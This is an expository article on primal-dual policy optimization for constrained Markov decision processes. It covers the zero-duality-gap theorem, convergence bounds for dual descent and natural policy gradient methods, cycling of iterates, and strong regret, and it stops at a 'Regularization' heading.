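# Primal-dual policy optimization for constrained Markov decision processes: the duality gap and convergence

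## Constrained Markov decision processes and why their duality gap is zero

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the agent chooses an action, collects a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from experience how to make its total reward large. In a constrained MDP, one or more totals other than the reward must reach a threshold.

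Many tasks have this form. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the examples of a self-driving car that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort, and of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. An engineer could instead combine the aims into one sum with fixed weights. But Paternain, Chamon and colleagues point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that no simple relation connects the chosen weights to the resulting totals, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

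Most practical methods reintroduce the weights but have an algorithm set them, adjusting the weight on the constraint signal together with the agent's behaviour. This makes sense only if, for some choice of weight, the weighted problem has the same optimal value as the constrained problem. For constrained MDPs, such a weight exists under mild conditions, although the usual argument for expecting one does not apply.

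### Putting a price on the constraint

A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. Write r(s,a) for the reward and g(s,a) for the constraint signal. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later steps count for less. The reward value and the constraint value of a policy are its expected discounted totals:

V_r(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] and V_g(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t g(s_t, a_t)].

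The problem is to maximize V_r(π) over all policies with V_g(π) ≥ b. A safety limit has this form if g is minus the cost and b is minus the limit. The constraint applies to an expectation, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the limit on particular runs.

To price the constraint, pick a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier. Credit the agent with λ for each unit by which V_g exceeds b, and charge it λ for each unit of shortfall. The result is the Lagrangian:

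L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(V_g(π) − b).

With λ fixed, the Lagrangian is the value of an ordinary MDP with reward r + λg, minus a constant. This is useful in practice because any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied to that MDP. The dual function d(λ) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies at a given λ.

For every multiplier λ ≥ 0, d(λ) is an upper bound on the constrained optimum, which is the best reward value that a policy satisfying the constraint can reach. This property is called weak duality. It holds because such a policy has V_g ≥ b, so adding the term λ(V_g − b) cannot lower its reward value, and because d(λ) is a maximum over all policies, including those that violate the constraint. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the constrained optimum. Strong duality holds when this gap is zero.

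Take the smallest possible case, with one state and one step. The action "fast" has r = 1 and g = 0. The action "careful" has r = 0 and g = 1. The threshold is b = 0.5. If the agent chooses "fast" with probability p, then V_r = p and V_g = 1 − p, so the constraint allows p up to 0.5 and the best feasible reward is 0.5. The Lagrangian is p + λ(0.5 − p). Below λ = 1 it is largest at p = 1, which gives d(λ) = 1 − 0.5λ; above λ = 1 it is largest at p = 0, which gives d(λ) = 0.5λ. So the bound starts at 1 when the price is zero, falls to 0.75 at λ = 0.5 and to 0.5 at λ = 1, and then climbs again. Its minimum equals the best feasible reward, and the gap is zero. (At λ = 1 every p does equally well, so the right price does not by itself single out the right policy.)

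Now suppose the agent may not randomize. Only "careful" meets the threshold, so the best feasible reward drops to 0. The dual function doesn't change, because the maximum that defines it was already attained at p = 0 or p = 1. The gap is now 0.5. Whether the gap is zero thus depends on which policies are allowed, and randomization matters here, unlike in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy is always optimal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

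### Why one would expect a gap

The textbook guarantee of strong duality applies to convex problems, in which the objective is concave (its value at the average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points) and the feasible set is convex (it contains the average of any two of its points). Both conditions hold in the one-step example because V_r and V_g are linear in p. They generally fail with more than one step. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove this with a small constrained MDP in which the reward value is not concave in the policy and the set of feasible policies is not convex.

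Expected return need not be concave in a policy's action probabilities, and the set of policies that satisfy the constraints need not be convex, because action probabilities multiply along a path. If an agent goes through one door with probability x and then a second door with probability y, it reaches the far room with probability xy. If that room holds a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the policy x = y = 0 earns 0 and the policy x = y = 1 earns 1, but the policy halfway between them earns only 0.25, when concavity would require at least 0.5. If the room is instead dangerous, and the probability of reaching it must not exceed 0.2, the policies x = 1, y = 0 and x = 0, y = 1 both satisfy the limit because they never reach the room. Their average, x = y = 0.5, reaches it with probability 0.25 and violates the limit.

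### The zero-duality-gap theorem

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is still zero. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the reward and constraint signals are bounded and that the Slater condition holds, meaning that some policy satisfies the constraint with a strict margin ξ > 0, so that V_g ≥ b + ξ. In the running example, the policy that always chooses "careful" has V_g = 1, a margin of 0.5.

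The proof works by a change of variables. Instead of describing a policy by its action probabilities, describe it by where the agent spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Because the signals are bounded, one may exchange the infinite sum and the expectation in the definition of value, and this gives

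V_r(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a),

with the same formula for V_g. Both values are linear in ρ. If one occupancy measure is the average of two others, its reward value and its constraint value are the averages of theirs. All the curvature in the two-door example sits in the step from action probabilities to occupancy, and none in the step from occupancy to value.

Linearity alone is not enough, though. The average of two occupancy measures must itself be the occupancy measure of some policy, or in other words the set of occupancy measures must be convex. For finitely many states and actions the argument is short. Write μ(s) for the probability of starting in s and P(s|s',a') for the transition probabilities. Every occupancy measure satisfies one balance equation per state,

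Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} ρ(s',a') P(s|s',a'),

because the agent is in s either at the start or by arriving from somewhere. These equations are linear, so the average of two solutions is again a solution. And from any nonnegative solution one can read off a policy:

π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_{a'} ρ(s,a'),

with arbitrary probabilities in states where the denominator is zero. Under this policy the balance equations become a linear system for the time spent in each state, and since γ < 1 the system has exactly one solution. The time the agent actually spends under π solves it, and so do the state totals of ρ. They must coincide, so ρ is the occupancy measure of π.

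Mixing occupancy measures differs from averaging action probabilities state by state. A two-state chain with γ = 0.5 shows the difference. The agent starts in s0, where action a0 keeps it there and action a1 sends it to s1, and from s1 it always returns to s0. If the agent always plays a0, it spends all its time in s0. If it always plays a1, it alternates, and its discounted time splits into 2/3 in s0 and 1/3 in s1. An equal mix of the two occupancy measures puts 1/2 on (s0, a0), 1/3 on (s0, a1) and 1/6 on s1. The corresponding policy has π(a1|s0) = (1/3)/(5/6) = 0.4, which is below 0.5 because the policy that always plays a1 is in s0 less often, so its choice there carries less weight. Averaging the action probabilities would give 0.5, and the agent would spend 1/5 of its time in s1 instead of 1/6. Tossing a fair coin at the start of the episode and following the selected policy to the end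 also gives the mixed occupancy, without any computation. This is called a mixture policy, and Borkar (1988) suggested it as a practical device in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*.

To get from a convex set of occupancy measures to a zero gap, let v(τ) be the best reward value when the threshold moves from b to b + τ. Take two shifts, τ1 and τ2, and a best policy for each. The policy whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs has a constraint value of at least b + (τ1 + τ2)/2 and a reward value of (v(τ1) + v(τ2))/2. The best policy for the average shift does at least as well. The same argument holds for any other weights, and the inequality is trivial if no policy can meet one of the shifted thresholds. So v is concave, even though V_r is not concave in the policy.

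Concavity of v makes the duality gap zero, as a graph of v shows. By the definition of the dual function, v(τ) ≤ d(λ) − λτ for every τ, so the line with slope −λ and height d(λ) at τ = 0 lies on or above the graph of v. It is the lowest line of that slope to do so. Minimizing the dual function means choosing the slope that makes the line's height at τ = 0 as small as possible. If v is concave, some line touches the graph at τ = 0, where its height is v(0), the constrained optimum. The Slater condition puts τ = 0 strictly inside the range of thresholds that policies can meet, so the touching line is not vertical and its slope is finite.

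In the running example, v(τ) = 0.5 − τ for shifts between −0.5 and 0.5, so the touching line has slope −1, which matches the best multiplier of 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this multiplier a shadow price, the rate at which the best reward improves as the constraint is relaxed. Without randomization, v is a staircase with height 1 for shifts up to −0.5 and height 0 from there up to 0.5. Among the lines that lie on or above both corners, the lowest at τ = 0 has height 0.5 there. The staircase has height 0 at that point, which gives the gap of 0.5 found earlier.

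### Who proved what

Much of this was well established before 2019. Borkar's 1988 paper proves that the discounted occupancy measures form a compact convex set and that stationary randomized policies, which depend only on the current state, attain every measure in it. Borkar also used this result to show that constrained problems have optimal policies of this kind. For finite problems, Ding and colleagues credit strong duality to a theorem in Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that the relevant pair of linear programs has no duality gap on countable state spaces. Hernández-Lerma and González-Hernández (2000), in *Constrained Markov control processes in Borel spaces*, did the same for a general class of spaces that includes continuous ones.

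Paternain and colleagues added a statement of the zero-gap result in terms of policies, for researchers who were already using multipliers without knowing how much they might lose by doing so. They also bounded the gap for neural-network policies and analyzed an algorithm that works on the dual function.

One step in their proof is not fully supported. They allow continuous state and action spaces but take the convexity and compactness of the set of occupancy measures from Borkar's Theorem 3.1, which covers countable state spaces. Work on the continuous case usually assumes more than bounded signals. For instance, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* requires continuity conditions on the transition probabilities and semicontinuous rewards. I don't think this threatens the theorem, because the concavity argument still works with nearly optimal policies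 in place of optimal ones, and the extra conditions mainly serve to guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

*(Drafting slip in the last sentence, which should read: "This does not threaten the theorem itself: the concavity argument goes through with nearly optimal policies in place of optimal ones, and the extra conditions mainly serve to guarantee that an optimal policy exists.")*

### Testing the premises

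Suppose first that there is no Slater point. Raise the threshold in the running example to b = 1, so that only "careful" is feasible and nothing exceeds the threshold. The best feasible reward is 0. The dual function is 1 − λ up to λ = 1 and 0 from there on, so the gap is still zero, but now every λ ≥ 1 is a best multiplier and the set of best multipliers has no upper end. With a Slater policy π̄ of margin ξ this cannot happen. Ding and colleagues show that every best multiplier λ* satisfies

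λ* ≤ (V_r* − V_r(π̄)) / ξ,

where V_r* is the constrained optimum. The reason is that V_r* = d(λ*) ≥ L(π̄, λ*) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*ξ. At b = 0.5 the bound is (0.5 − 0)/0.5 = 1, which is exactly the best multiplier. As the margin shrinks, the bound grows without limit.

With infinitely many actions, an optimal multiplier may not exist. Let the agent choose a number a between 0 and 1, with r = a, g = −a² and b = 0. Only a = 0 is feasible, and its reward is 0. For λ ≥ 1/2 the dual function is 1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. This cannot happen in finite constrained MDPs, because they are linear programs in the occupancy measure. A feasible linear program with a finite optimum has zero duality gap and an optimal multiplier, with or without a Slater point. In the finite case, the Slater condition therefore mostly keeps the multiplier bounded.

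A more serious failure occurs when the reward value and the constraint value no longer depend on the same occupancy measure. This happens in robust constrained reinforcement learning, where the designer knows only a range for the transition probabilities and judges each policy by its worst case. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, constructed an example with a positive gap. It is the two-state chain above, except that action a1 keeps the agent in s0 with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent earns reward in s0 and constraint signal in s1. The worst case for the reward is therefore 0.25, where a1 often moves the agent to s1, and the worst case for the constraint is 0.75, where it seldom does.

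Ma and colleagues set the threshold at 1 and report a duality gap of 21/22, but these numbers need correcting. At their parameter values, no policy has a worst-case constraint value above 2/9, so the problem has no feasible policy. The construction itself is sound. With γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 1/9, by their value formulas, the agent must play a1 with probability at least 8/17 (about 0.47), and the best worst-case reward is then 1.7. The minimum of the dual function is about 1.727, so the gap is small but positive, at about 0.027.

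Suppose a fair coin decides between always playing a0 and always playing a1. This mixture has a worst-case reward of about 1.727 and a worst-case constraint value of 1/9, so it meets the threshold and attains the dual bound. In an ordinary constrained MDP, a single stationary policy would match both values. Here, no single policy can, because matching the reward requires playing a1 with probability 8/19 (about 0.42), while matching the constraint requires 8/17 (about 0.47).

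The gap therefore closes if the agent may draw its policy at random at the start. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang and co-authors proved strong duality for robust problems in 2024 by changing the policy space in this way. Ma and colleagues keep the original policy space and propose an algorithm without multipliers. They grant, however, that a positive gap alone does not rule out convergence of a method that uses multipliers.

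## Convergence on average: dual descent and the natural policy gradient primal-dual method

The zero-gap theorem guarantees that a suitable multiplier λ exists, but an algorithm still has to find it, along with a matching policy. Finding λ is the easier task. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with slope V_g(π) − b. The dual function is the maximum of these lines over all policies, so it is convex regardless of how the Lagrangian depends on the policy. With one constraint, the search for λ is also one-dimensional.

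### Dual descent with an approximate solver

Paternain and colleagues search for the price by dual descent. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes the Lagrangian at the current multiplier λ_k and returns a policy π_{k+1}. The multiplier then moves against the slope,

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k − η(V_g(π_{k+1}) − b)),

where η is a step size. The price rises if the policy falls short of the threshold and drops if the policy has constraint value to spare.

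A learning algorithm seldom finds the exact maximum, so Paternain and colleagues assume that the solver comes within δ of it at every multiplier. This is a large assumption, because the priced problem is not concave in the policy, and they support it only by pointing to how well such algorithms perform in practice. Under it, their Theorem 3 shows that after at most (λ_0 − λ*)²/(2ηε) rounds

d(λ_K) ≤ V_r* + ηB/2 + δ + ε,

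where B is a bound on the squared slope. (A policy class that cannot represent every policy may also pull the dual value below V_r*, by an amount proportional to the representation error.) The term ηB/2 comes from the fixed step size, and more rounds do not shrink it. Bringing it down to order ε takes a step size of order ε and hence about 1/ε² rounds, each of them a full reinforcement learning problem.

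The theorem bounds the dual value, which can be almost right while the policy is badly wrong. In the one-step example with the actions "fast" and "careful", the best multiplier is 1 and the optimum is 0.5. At λ = 0.99 the dual value is 0.505, one percent too high, but the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian always chooses "fast", and its constraint value is 0 against a threshold of 0.5. At λ = 1.01 the dual value is again 0.505, but the maximizing policy always chooses "careful" and gets zero reward. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. Paternain and colleagues describe their result as convergence to the optimal solution, but they prove this only for the value.

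They also tested a variant that requires less computation because it takes a single policy gradient step per round instead of fully maximizing the Lagrangian. An agent in a gridworld had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges, and the constraint required it to avoid the unsafe bridge, which was on the shorter route, with probability 99%. When an exact shortest-path solver maximized the Lagrangian in each round, the duality gap effectively vanished. The gap shrank more slowly with single gradient steps, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. One gradient step does not generally bring a policy within a small δ of the maximum, so this variant needs a separate proof.

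### One step of NPG-PD

*Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives such a proof for an algorithm called NPG-PD. Each iteration takes one step on the policy and one on the multiplier. In the simplest version, the policy is a softmax table, where every state-action pair has a score θ(s,a) and π(a|s) is proportional to exp(θ(s,a)).

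The policy step depends on advantages. The advantage A_r(s,a) is the extra reward value from taking action a once in state s and then following the policy, rather than following it throughout. A_g(s,a) is the same quantity for the constraint signal, and A_L = A_r + λA_g is the advantage for the Lagrangian at the current multiplier λ.

For a tabular softmax policy, the ordinary gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to θ(s,a) is the product of A_L(s,a)/(1 − γ), the share of time the agent spends in s, and π(a|s). Even if a is an excellent action, θ(s,a) therefore hardly changes when the policy seldom visits s or seldom takes a there. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can make convergence impractically slow even without a constraint.

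The natural gradient measures the length of a step by how much the action probabilities change, not by how much the scores change. To compute it, one multiplies the ordinary gradient by the (pseudo-)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the probabilities respond to each score. For a softmax table, the two troublesome factors cancel, and the step simply adds η₁A_L(s,a)/(1 − γ) to each score. In terms of probabilities,

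π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) · exp(η₁A_L(s,a)/(1 − γ)) / Z_t(s),

where Z_t(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Actions with a positive priced advantage gain weight relative to the others, and rare actions grow by the same factor as common ones.

The multiplier step is

λ_{t+1} = clip(λ_t − η₂(V_g(π_t) − b)),

where "clip" moves any value outside the interval [0, 2/((1 − γ)ξ)] to its nearest end. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so reward values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and by the Slater bound no best multiplier exceeds 1/((1 − γ)ξ). The interval is twice that long, for a reason that appears in the proof. To set it, the designer needs a lower estimate of the margin ξ.

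In the one-step example, γ is effectively 0 and the prescribed policy step size is η₁ = 2 log 2. Each policy step then multiplies the odds of "fast" against "careful" by 4^(1−λ). Starting from even odds and a multiplier λ of zero, the first step gives odds of 4 to 1, so the agent chooses "fast" with probability 0.8. λ stays at zero in that step because the starting policy met the threshold exactly. In the next step the constraint value is 0.2, and λ rises by 0.3η₂. The probability of "fast" keeps rising until λ passes 1.

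### The guarantee in numbers

The main theorem for softmax tables, in the version by Ding and colleagues that appeared in a journal in 2025, fixes the number of steps T in advance and sets η₁ = 2 log|A| and η₂ = 2(1 − γ)/√T, where |A| is the number of actions. Then

(1/T) Σ_t (V_r* − V_r(π_t)) ≤ 7/((1 − γ)²√T),

[(1/T) Σ_t (b − V_g(π_t))]₊ ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√T),

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Both averages run over the iterates, the successive policies π_0, …, π_{T−1}. This is a global guarantee: the comparison is with the best policy that satisfies the constraint, not with a local optimum.

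The bound guarantees an average reward gap of at most 1% of the value range 1/(1 − γ) once √T ≥ 700/(1 − γ), which takes about 4.9 × 10⁷ iterations at γ = 0.9 and 4.9 × 10⁹ at γ = 0.99. The bound on the violation also depends heavily on the Slater margin ξ. At γ = 0.9 and T = 4.9 × 10⁷, it is 0.9% of the value range if ξ = 1, 2.9% if ξ = 0.1, and 29% if ξ = 0.01.

These figures come from a worst-case guarantee, so they do not predict how long a particular problem will take. The constants depend partly on details of the proof. In 2020, Ding and colleagues had a 4 in place of the 7, with half the multiplier step size, which would cut the first figure to 1.6 × 10⁷. The form of the bound is more informative than its constants. It implies that halving the error takes four times as many iterations.

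A designer can eliminate the average violation by running the same algorithm with a slightly stricter threshold, b + δ. Ding and colleagues show that for a small enough target error ε, a δ of order ε removes the average violation after about 1/ε² iterations and keeps the average reward gap of order ε.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from an exact identity, the performance-difference lemma. For any two policies π and π',

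V_r(π) − V_r(π') = (1/(1 − γ)) E[A_r^{π'}(s,a)],

where the expectation is over the states and actions that π visits and the advantages are those of π'. The same holds for g. With the optimal policy π* as π and the current iterate as π', the lemma turns a comparison of whole policies into an average of comparisons at single states. In a convex problem, concavity would do this job.

At each state the reweighting rule is the multiplicative weights method from online learning, and one can bound its regret, meaning how much more the best fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. Taking logarithms of the update gives

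η₁A_L(s,a)/(1 − γ) = log(π_{t+1}(a|s)/π_t(a|s)) + log Z_t(s).

The first term on the right, averaged over actions drawn from π*, is the amount by which the step reduces the relative entropy between π* and the iterate. Relative entropy measures how far apart two distributions are. Over T steps these reductions telescope, so their sum is the initial relative entropy minus the final one. If the starting policy is uniform, this sum is at most log|A|.

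That leaves the log Z_t terms. Ding and colleagues bound them by the improvement in V_r + λ_tV_g from one iterate to the next, which is never negative, although V_r or V_g alone may get worse. With a constant price these improvements would telescope too. The price moves by at most η₂/(1 − γ) per step, so they nearly do, and the result is

(1/T) Σ_t [V_r* − V_r(π_t) + λ_t(V_g(π*) − V_g(π_t))] ≤ log|A|/(η₁T) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + 2η₂/(1 − γ)³.

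Squaring the multiplier's update and summing over all steps gives another telescoping sum, so the multiplier-weighted constraint term on the left averages at least −η₂/(2(1 − γ)²). Moving that term to the right gives the bound on the reward gap. The argument so far has not used strong duality.

The violation needs it. Repeating the squaring argument with distances from the top of the interval, C = 2/((1 − γ)ξ), gives

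average reward gap + C × average violation ≤ e_T,

where the average violation is the left-hand side of the second bound in the theorem and e_T shrinks like 1/√T. This does not yet bound the violation, because the reward gap can be negative: a policy that breaks the constraint may earn more than V_r*. The zero duality gap limits how much more. For every policy,

V_r(π) + λ*(V_g(π) − b) ≤ d(λ*) = V_r*,

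so each unit of violation buys at most λ* units of extra reward. The sum charges C for that unit, and C is at least 2λ* because the interval is twice as long as the Slater bound requires. Hence the average violation is at most 2e_T/C. If there were a duality gap Δ > 0, the last equality would become d(λ*) = V_r* + Δ, and the same steps would give 2(e_T + Δ)/C, which does not vanish however long the algorithm runs.

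The proof also shows how to choose the step size η₂. A large step makes the Lagrange multiplier fluctuate, which adds an error proportional to η₂. A small step makes the multiplier slow to reach the right level, which adds an error proportional to 1/(η₂T). The two errors balance when η₂ is of order 1/√T.

### States, function approximation and samples

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. The states enter the proof only through an average over those that π* visits, and this average does not grow with the number of states. The number of actions enters through log|A|, which the choice of η₁ cancels. The number of iterations is therefore independent of the problem's size, but the computation and data needed for each iteration grow with it, because each iteration updates every entry of the table and assumes exact advantages.

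Ding and colleagues proved much weaker bounds for the plain policy gradient. They analyzed a version that adjusts the action probabilities directly, and both of its error bounds shrink like 1/T^(1/4), so halving the error takes sixteen times as many iterations. The bounds also grow with the number of states times the number of actions, and with how poorly the starting distribution covers the states that π* visits. The algorithm must also start from a policy whose reward value is at least V_r*. This rate and the faster one for the natural policy gradient are both upper limits on the error, and Ding and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could improve the slower rate.

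With a neural network or another restricted class of policies, an error remains that no number of iterations removes. Each natural gradient step amounts to a least-squares fit of the advantages, using the directions in which the parameters can move the policy. The fit may be imperfect, and a fit made on the states the current policy visits may be poor on the states π* visits. Write ε_bias for the mean squared error there. For smooth policy classes, the reward bound then contains the extra term

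((1 + 2/ξ)/(1 − γ)²) · √ε_bias,

plus a similar term for estimation error. At γ = 0.99 and ξ = 10, the factor in front is 12,000. Keeping this term below 1% of the value range would require a root-mean-square error below 0.0001 in advantages that can be as large as 100. I would not expect a deep network to meet that standard, so for networks the theorem mainly identifies which errors matter.

The 2020 analysis of restricted classes put no upper limit on the multiplier and proved a rate of only 1/T^(1/4) for the violation. The later version restores the limit and obtains 1/√T for both quantities. It also reduces the sample complexity, the number of simulated trajectories needed for an error of ε, from order 1/ε⁶ to order 1/ε⁴, using about 1/ε² iterations with about 1/ε² trajectories each.

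The sample-based result assumes that ε_bias is zero and that the data cover every direction of the parameter space to at least some degree σ. For a softmax table, σ is the smallest probability of sampling any state-action pair, so it is at most one divided by the number of pairs. The trajectory bound contains 1/σ, so it grows with the number of state-action pairs, although the iteration count does not.

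### The policy behind the average

All these guarantees concern the averages of V_r(π_t) and V_g(π_t). Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, a single policy attains both averages. In a small problem with known transition probabilities, one can compute this policy from a running average of the iterates' occupancy measures. With unknown transitions or a neural network, the occupancy measures are unavailable, and averaging the network's parameters would give a different policy.

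The general way to achieve the averages is to use a mixture policy, which here picks one of the T iterates at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, call such policies impractical, partly because they require storing every iterate. If each iterate is a table of 1,000 states and 10 actions at four bytes per entry, the 4.9 × 10⁷ iterates from the calculation above would take up about two terabytes.

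The random draw is the more serious objection. As Lu and colleagues point out, the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw, and any single iterate may violate it badly. If a company runs many episodes and draws afresh for each, its average cost will be near the limit, which is all the constrained problem requires. But a robot that draws one policy and keeps it has no such guarantee. Choosing the random index before training and stopping at that iterate would avoid the storage, but it would also commit the robot to a single draw. In practice, engineers usually skip the draw and deploy the final policy, and the theorem doesn't bound that policy's reward or violation.

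## Why the current policy can cycle, and methods that make it converge

A primal-dual run can be nearly optimal on average over its iterations and still end on a bad policy, for two reasons. The first is that the optimal multiplier may not determine a unique policy, so even knowing it exactly could lead to the wrong behaviour. The second is that the multiplier and the policy may circle their optimal values forever without converging.

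### The right price does not determine the policy

In the running example, every probability p of choosing "fast" maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, but only p = 0.5 solves the constrained problem.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example, which uses long-run averages instead of discounted totals. An agent moves among three locations. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much as possible in R0. An optimal policy picks each of the two available moves with probability 1/2 at every step, so the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each location.

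The Lagrangian replaces the constraints with multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, so the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent's best policy is to return to R0 every second step, which leaves too little time for R1 and R2. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent stays at the corresponding location forever. If both multipliers equal 1, which is optimal, every location gives the same reward, so all policies are tied.

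Because the duality gap is zero, an optimal constrained policy always maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal Lagrange multiplier, but maximizing the Lagrangian doesn't distinguish it from any other maximizers. Ties are unavoidable when the constrained problem requires a randomized policy, because some deterministic policy always maximizes the Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier too.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by continuing to update the multiplier after training. The agent learns a policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input and maximizes the Lagrangian for every multiplier value. During deployment, the agent measures the constraint signal over a short stretch of steps, raises the multiplier after a shortfall or lowers it after a surplus, and acts on the new value. In the three-location problem, the agent stays in R1 for whole stretches and then leaves, spending a third of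 its time there on average.

Their theorem assumes a Slater policy, bounded signals, and unbiased measurements of the constraint value. The long-run average of the constraint signal then meets the threshold with probability one, and the expected average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the multiplier's step size and B bounds the distance between a single signal and its threshold. This holds for a single robot on a single run, whereas the guarantee for a mixture policy holds only in expectation over the draw of the policy. However, the theorem doesn't limit the violation over any finite period, and the robot must measure the constraint signal for as long as it operates.

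In the same experiments, an ordinary primal-dual method had to relearn the policy as the multipliers changed. On the three-location problem, the multiplier for R1 passed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about 8,000 rollouts later. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, and a delay of this kind is enough to produce a cycle.

### The cycle in the running example

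Take the limit of very small steps. The natural gradient step of NPG-PD raises the log-odds of "fast" at rate 1 − λ, and the multiplier rises at the rate of the shortfall, which is p − 0.5. With a prime for the rate of change,

p' = p(1 − p)(1 − λ) and λ' = p − 0.5.

Suppose p is above 0.5 and λ is below 1. The constraint is violated, so λ rises. When λ passes 1, p begins to fall, but p is still above 0.5, so λ keeps rising. By the time p is back at 0.5, λ is well above 1, which pushes p below 0.5, and the same thing happens in reverse.

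The motion neither dies out nor grows. The quantity

E = (λ − 1)² − log(4p(1 − p))

stays constant, as one can check by differentiating it and substituting the two equations. It is zero at the optimum, p = 0.5 and λ = 1, and positive everywhere else, and its level curves are closed loops around that point. As long as λ stays above zero, the pair returns exactly to where it was. Over one loop the net change in λ is zero, so p averages exactly 0.5. The net change in the log-odds is also zero, so λ averages exactly 1. The averages are right, but the current policy never gets any closer to the optimum.

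A run that starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 0 has E = 1, and its loop just touches λ = 0. On this loop, p swings between about 0.10 and 0.90. The algorithm keeps λ from going negative, so a run on a larger loop reaches λ = 0 and stays there until p climbs back to 0.5. From then on, p and λ follow the loop with E = 1.

Real algorithms take discrete steps. With a step size of 0.1 for both variables, and both updates computed from the old values, a small loop takes about 126 steps. It widens by about 17% each time around, because each step follows the curve's tangent and lands slightly outside the curve. If the updates alternate, so that the multiplier step uses the newly updated policy, a small loop doesn't widen, but it doesn't shrink either.

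The step sizes in the NPG-PD theorem make the swings much larger. In a run of one million iterations, the odds of "fast" can quadruple in a single step, while λ moves by at most 0.001. Starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 0, the policy chooses "fast" more than 99% of the time after four steps. The multiplier takes about 1,000 steps to reach 1, and by then the odds favor "fast" so heavily that bringing them back to even takes about 1,000 more. The policy then chooses "careful" almost exclusively for the next 2,000 steps. Over the whole run, both averages are nearly perfect, as the theorem guarantees. But if the run stops at a random step, the final policy is about equally likely to violate the constraint or to earn almost nothing.

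### Violations that cancel

An engineer who trains in a simulator may care only about where the cycle stops. If the agent learns on the real system, every iterate is an episode that really happens, and the averages let caution in one episode make up for a violation in another. Researchers therefore distinguish two ways of adding up violations over K episodes:

weak: Σ_k (b − V_g(π_k)), and strong: Σ_k [b − V_g(π_k)]₊.

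In the million-iteration run above, the weak sum is close to zero and the strong sum is about 250,000. The same distinction applies to lost reward, and researchers call these sums weak and strong regret.

In 2020 Efroni and co-authors pointed out that the known bounds for primal-dual methods covered only the weak sums, and asked whether such a method could make the strong sums grow more slowly than K. Their own algorithms based on linear programming achieved growth of order √K, but these require a lot of computation in large problems. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues achieved the same order of growth with a dual method in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Their method needs a strictly feasible policy in advance and solves a harder optimization problem in every episode.

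*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual method, with a bound of order K^0.93. Under this bound, the guaranteed average violation falls so slowly that halving it takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes. In the paper's simulations of small random problems, the unregularized method kept violating the constraint, and changing its learning rate altered the speed of the oscillation but not its size. The loops above behave the same way, since multiplying both step sizes by the same factor changes how fast the pair travels but not which loop it is on.

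*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) lowered the bound to order √K, so halving the average takes only four times as many episodes. Its multiplier is zero if the current policy appears to satisfy the constraint, by an optimistic estimate, and otherwise equals a constant C larger than every possible best multiplier. Apart from estimation errors, the penalized value of a policy is then V_r − C × [violation]₊. No policy can raise this above V_r*, because the zero duality gap limits how much reward a policy can gain by violating the constraint. Every episode's loss is therefore at least zero, so losses in different episodes cannot cancel. The designer must know the Slater margin to set C. The result also limits only how many episodes can be bad, and the last episode may be one of them.

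### Regularization

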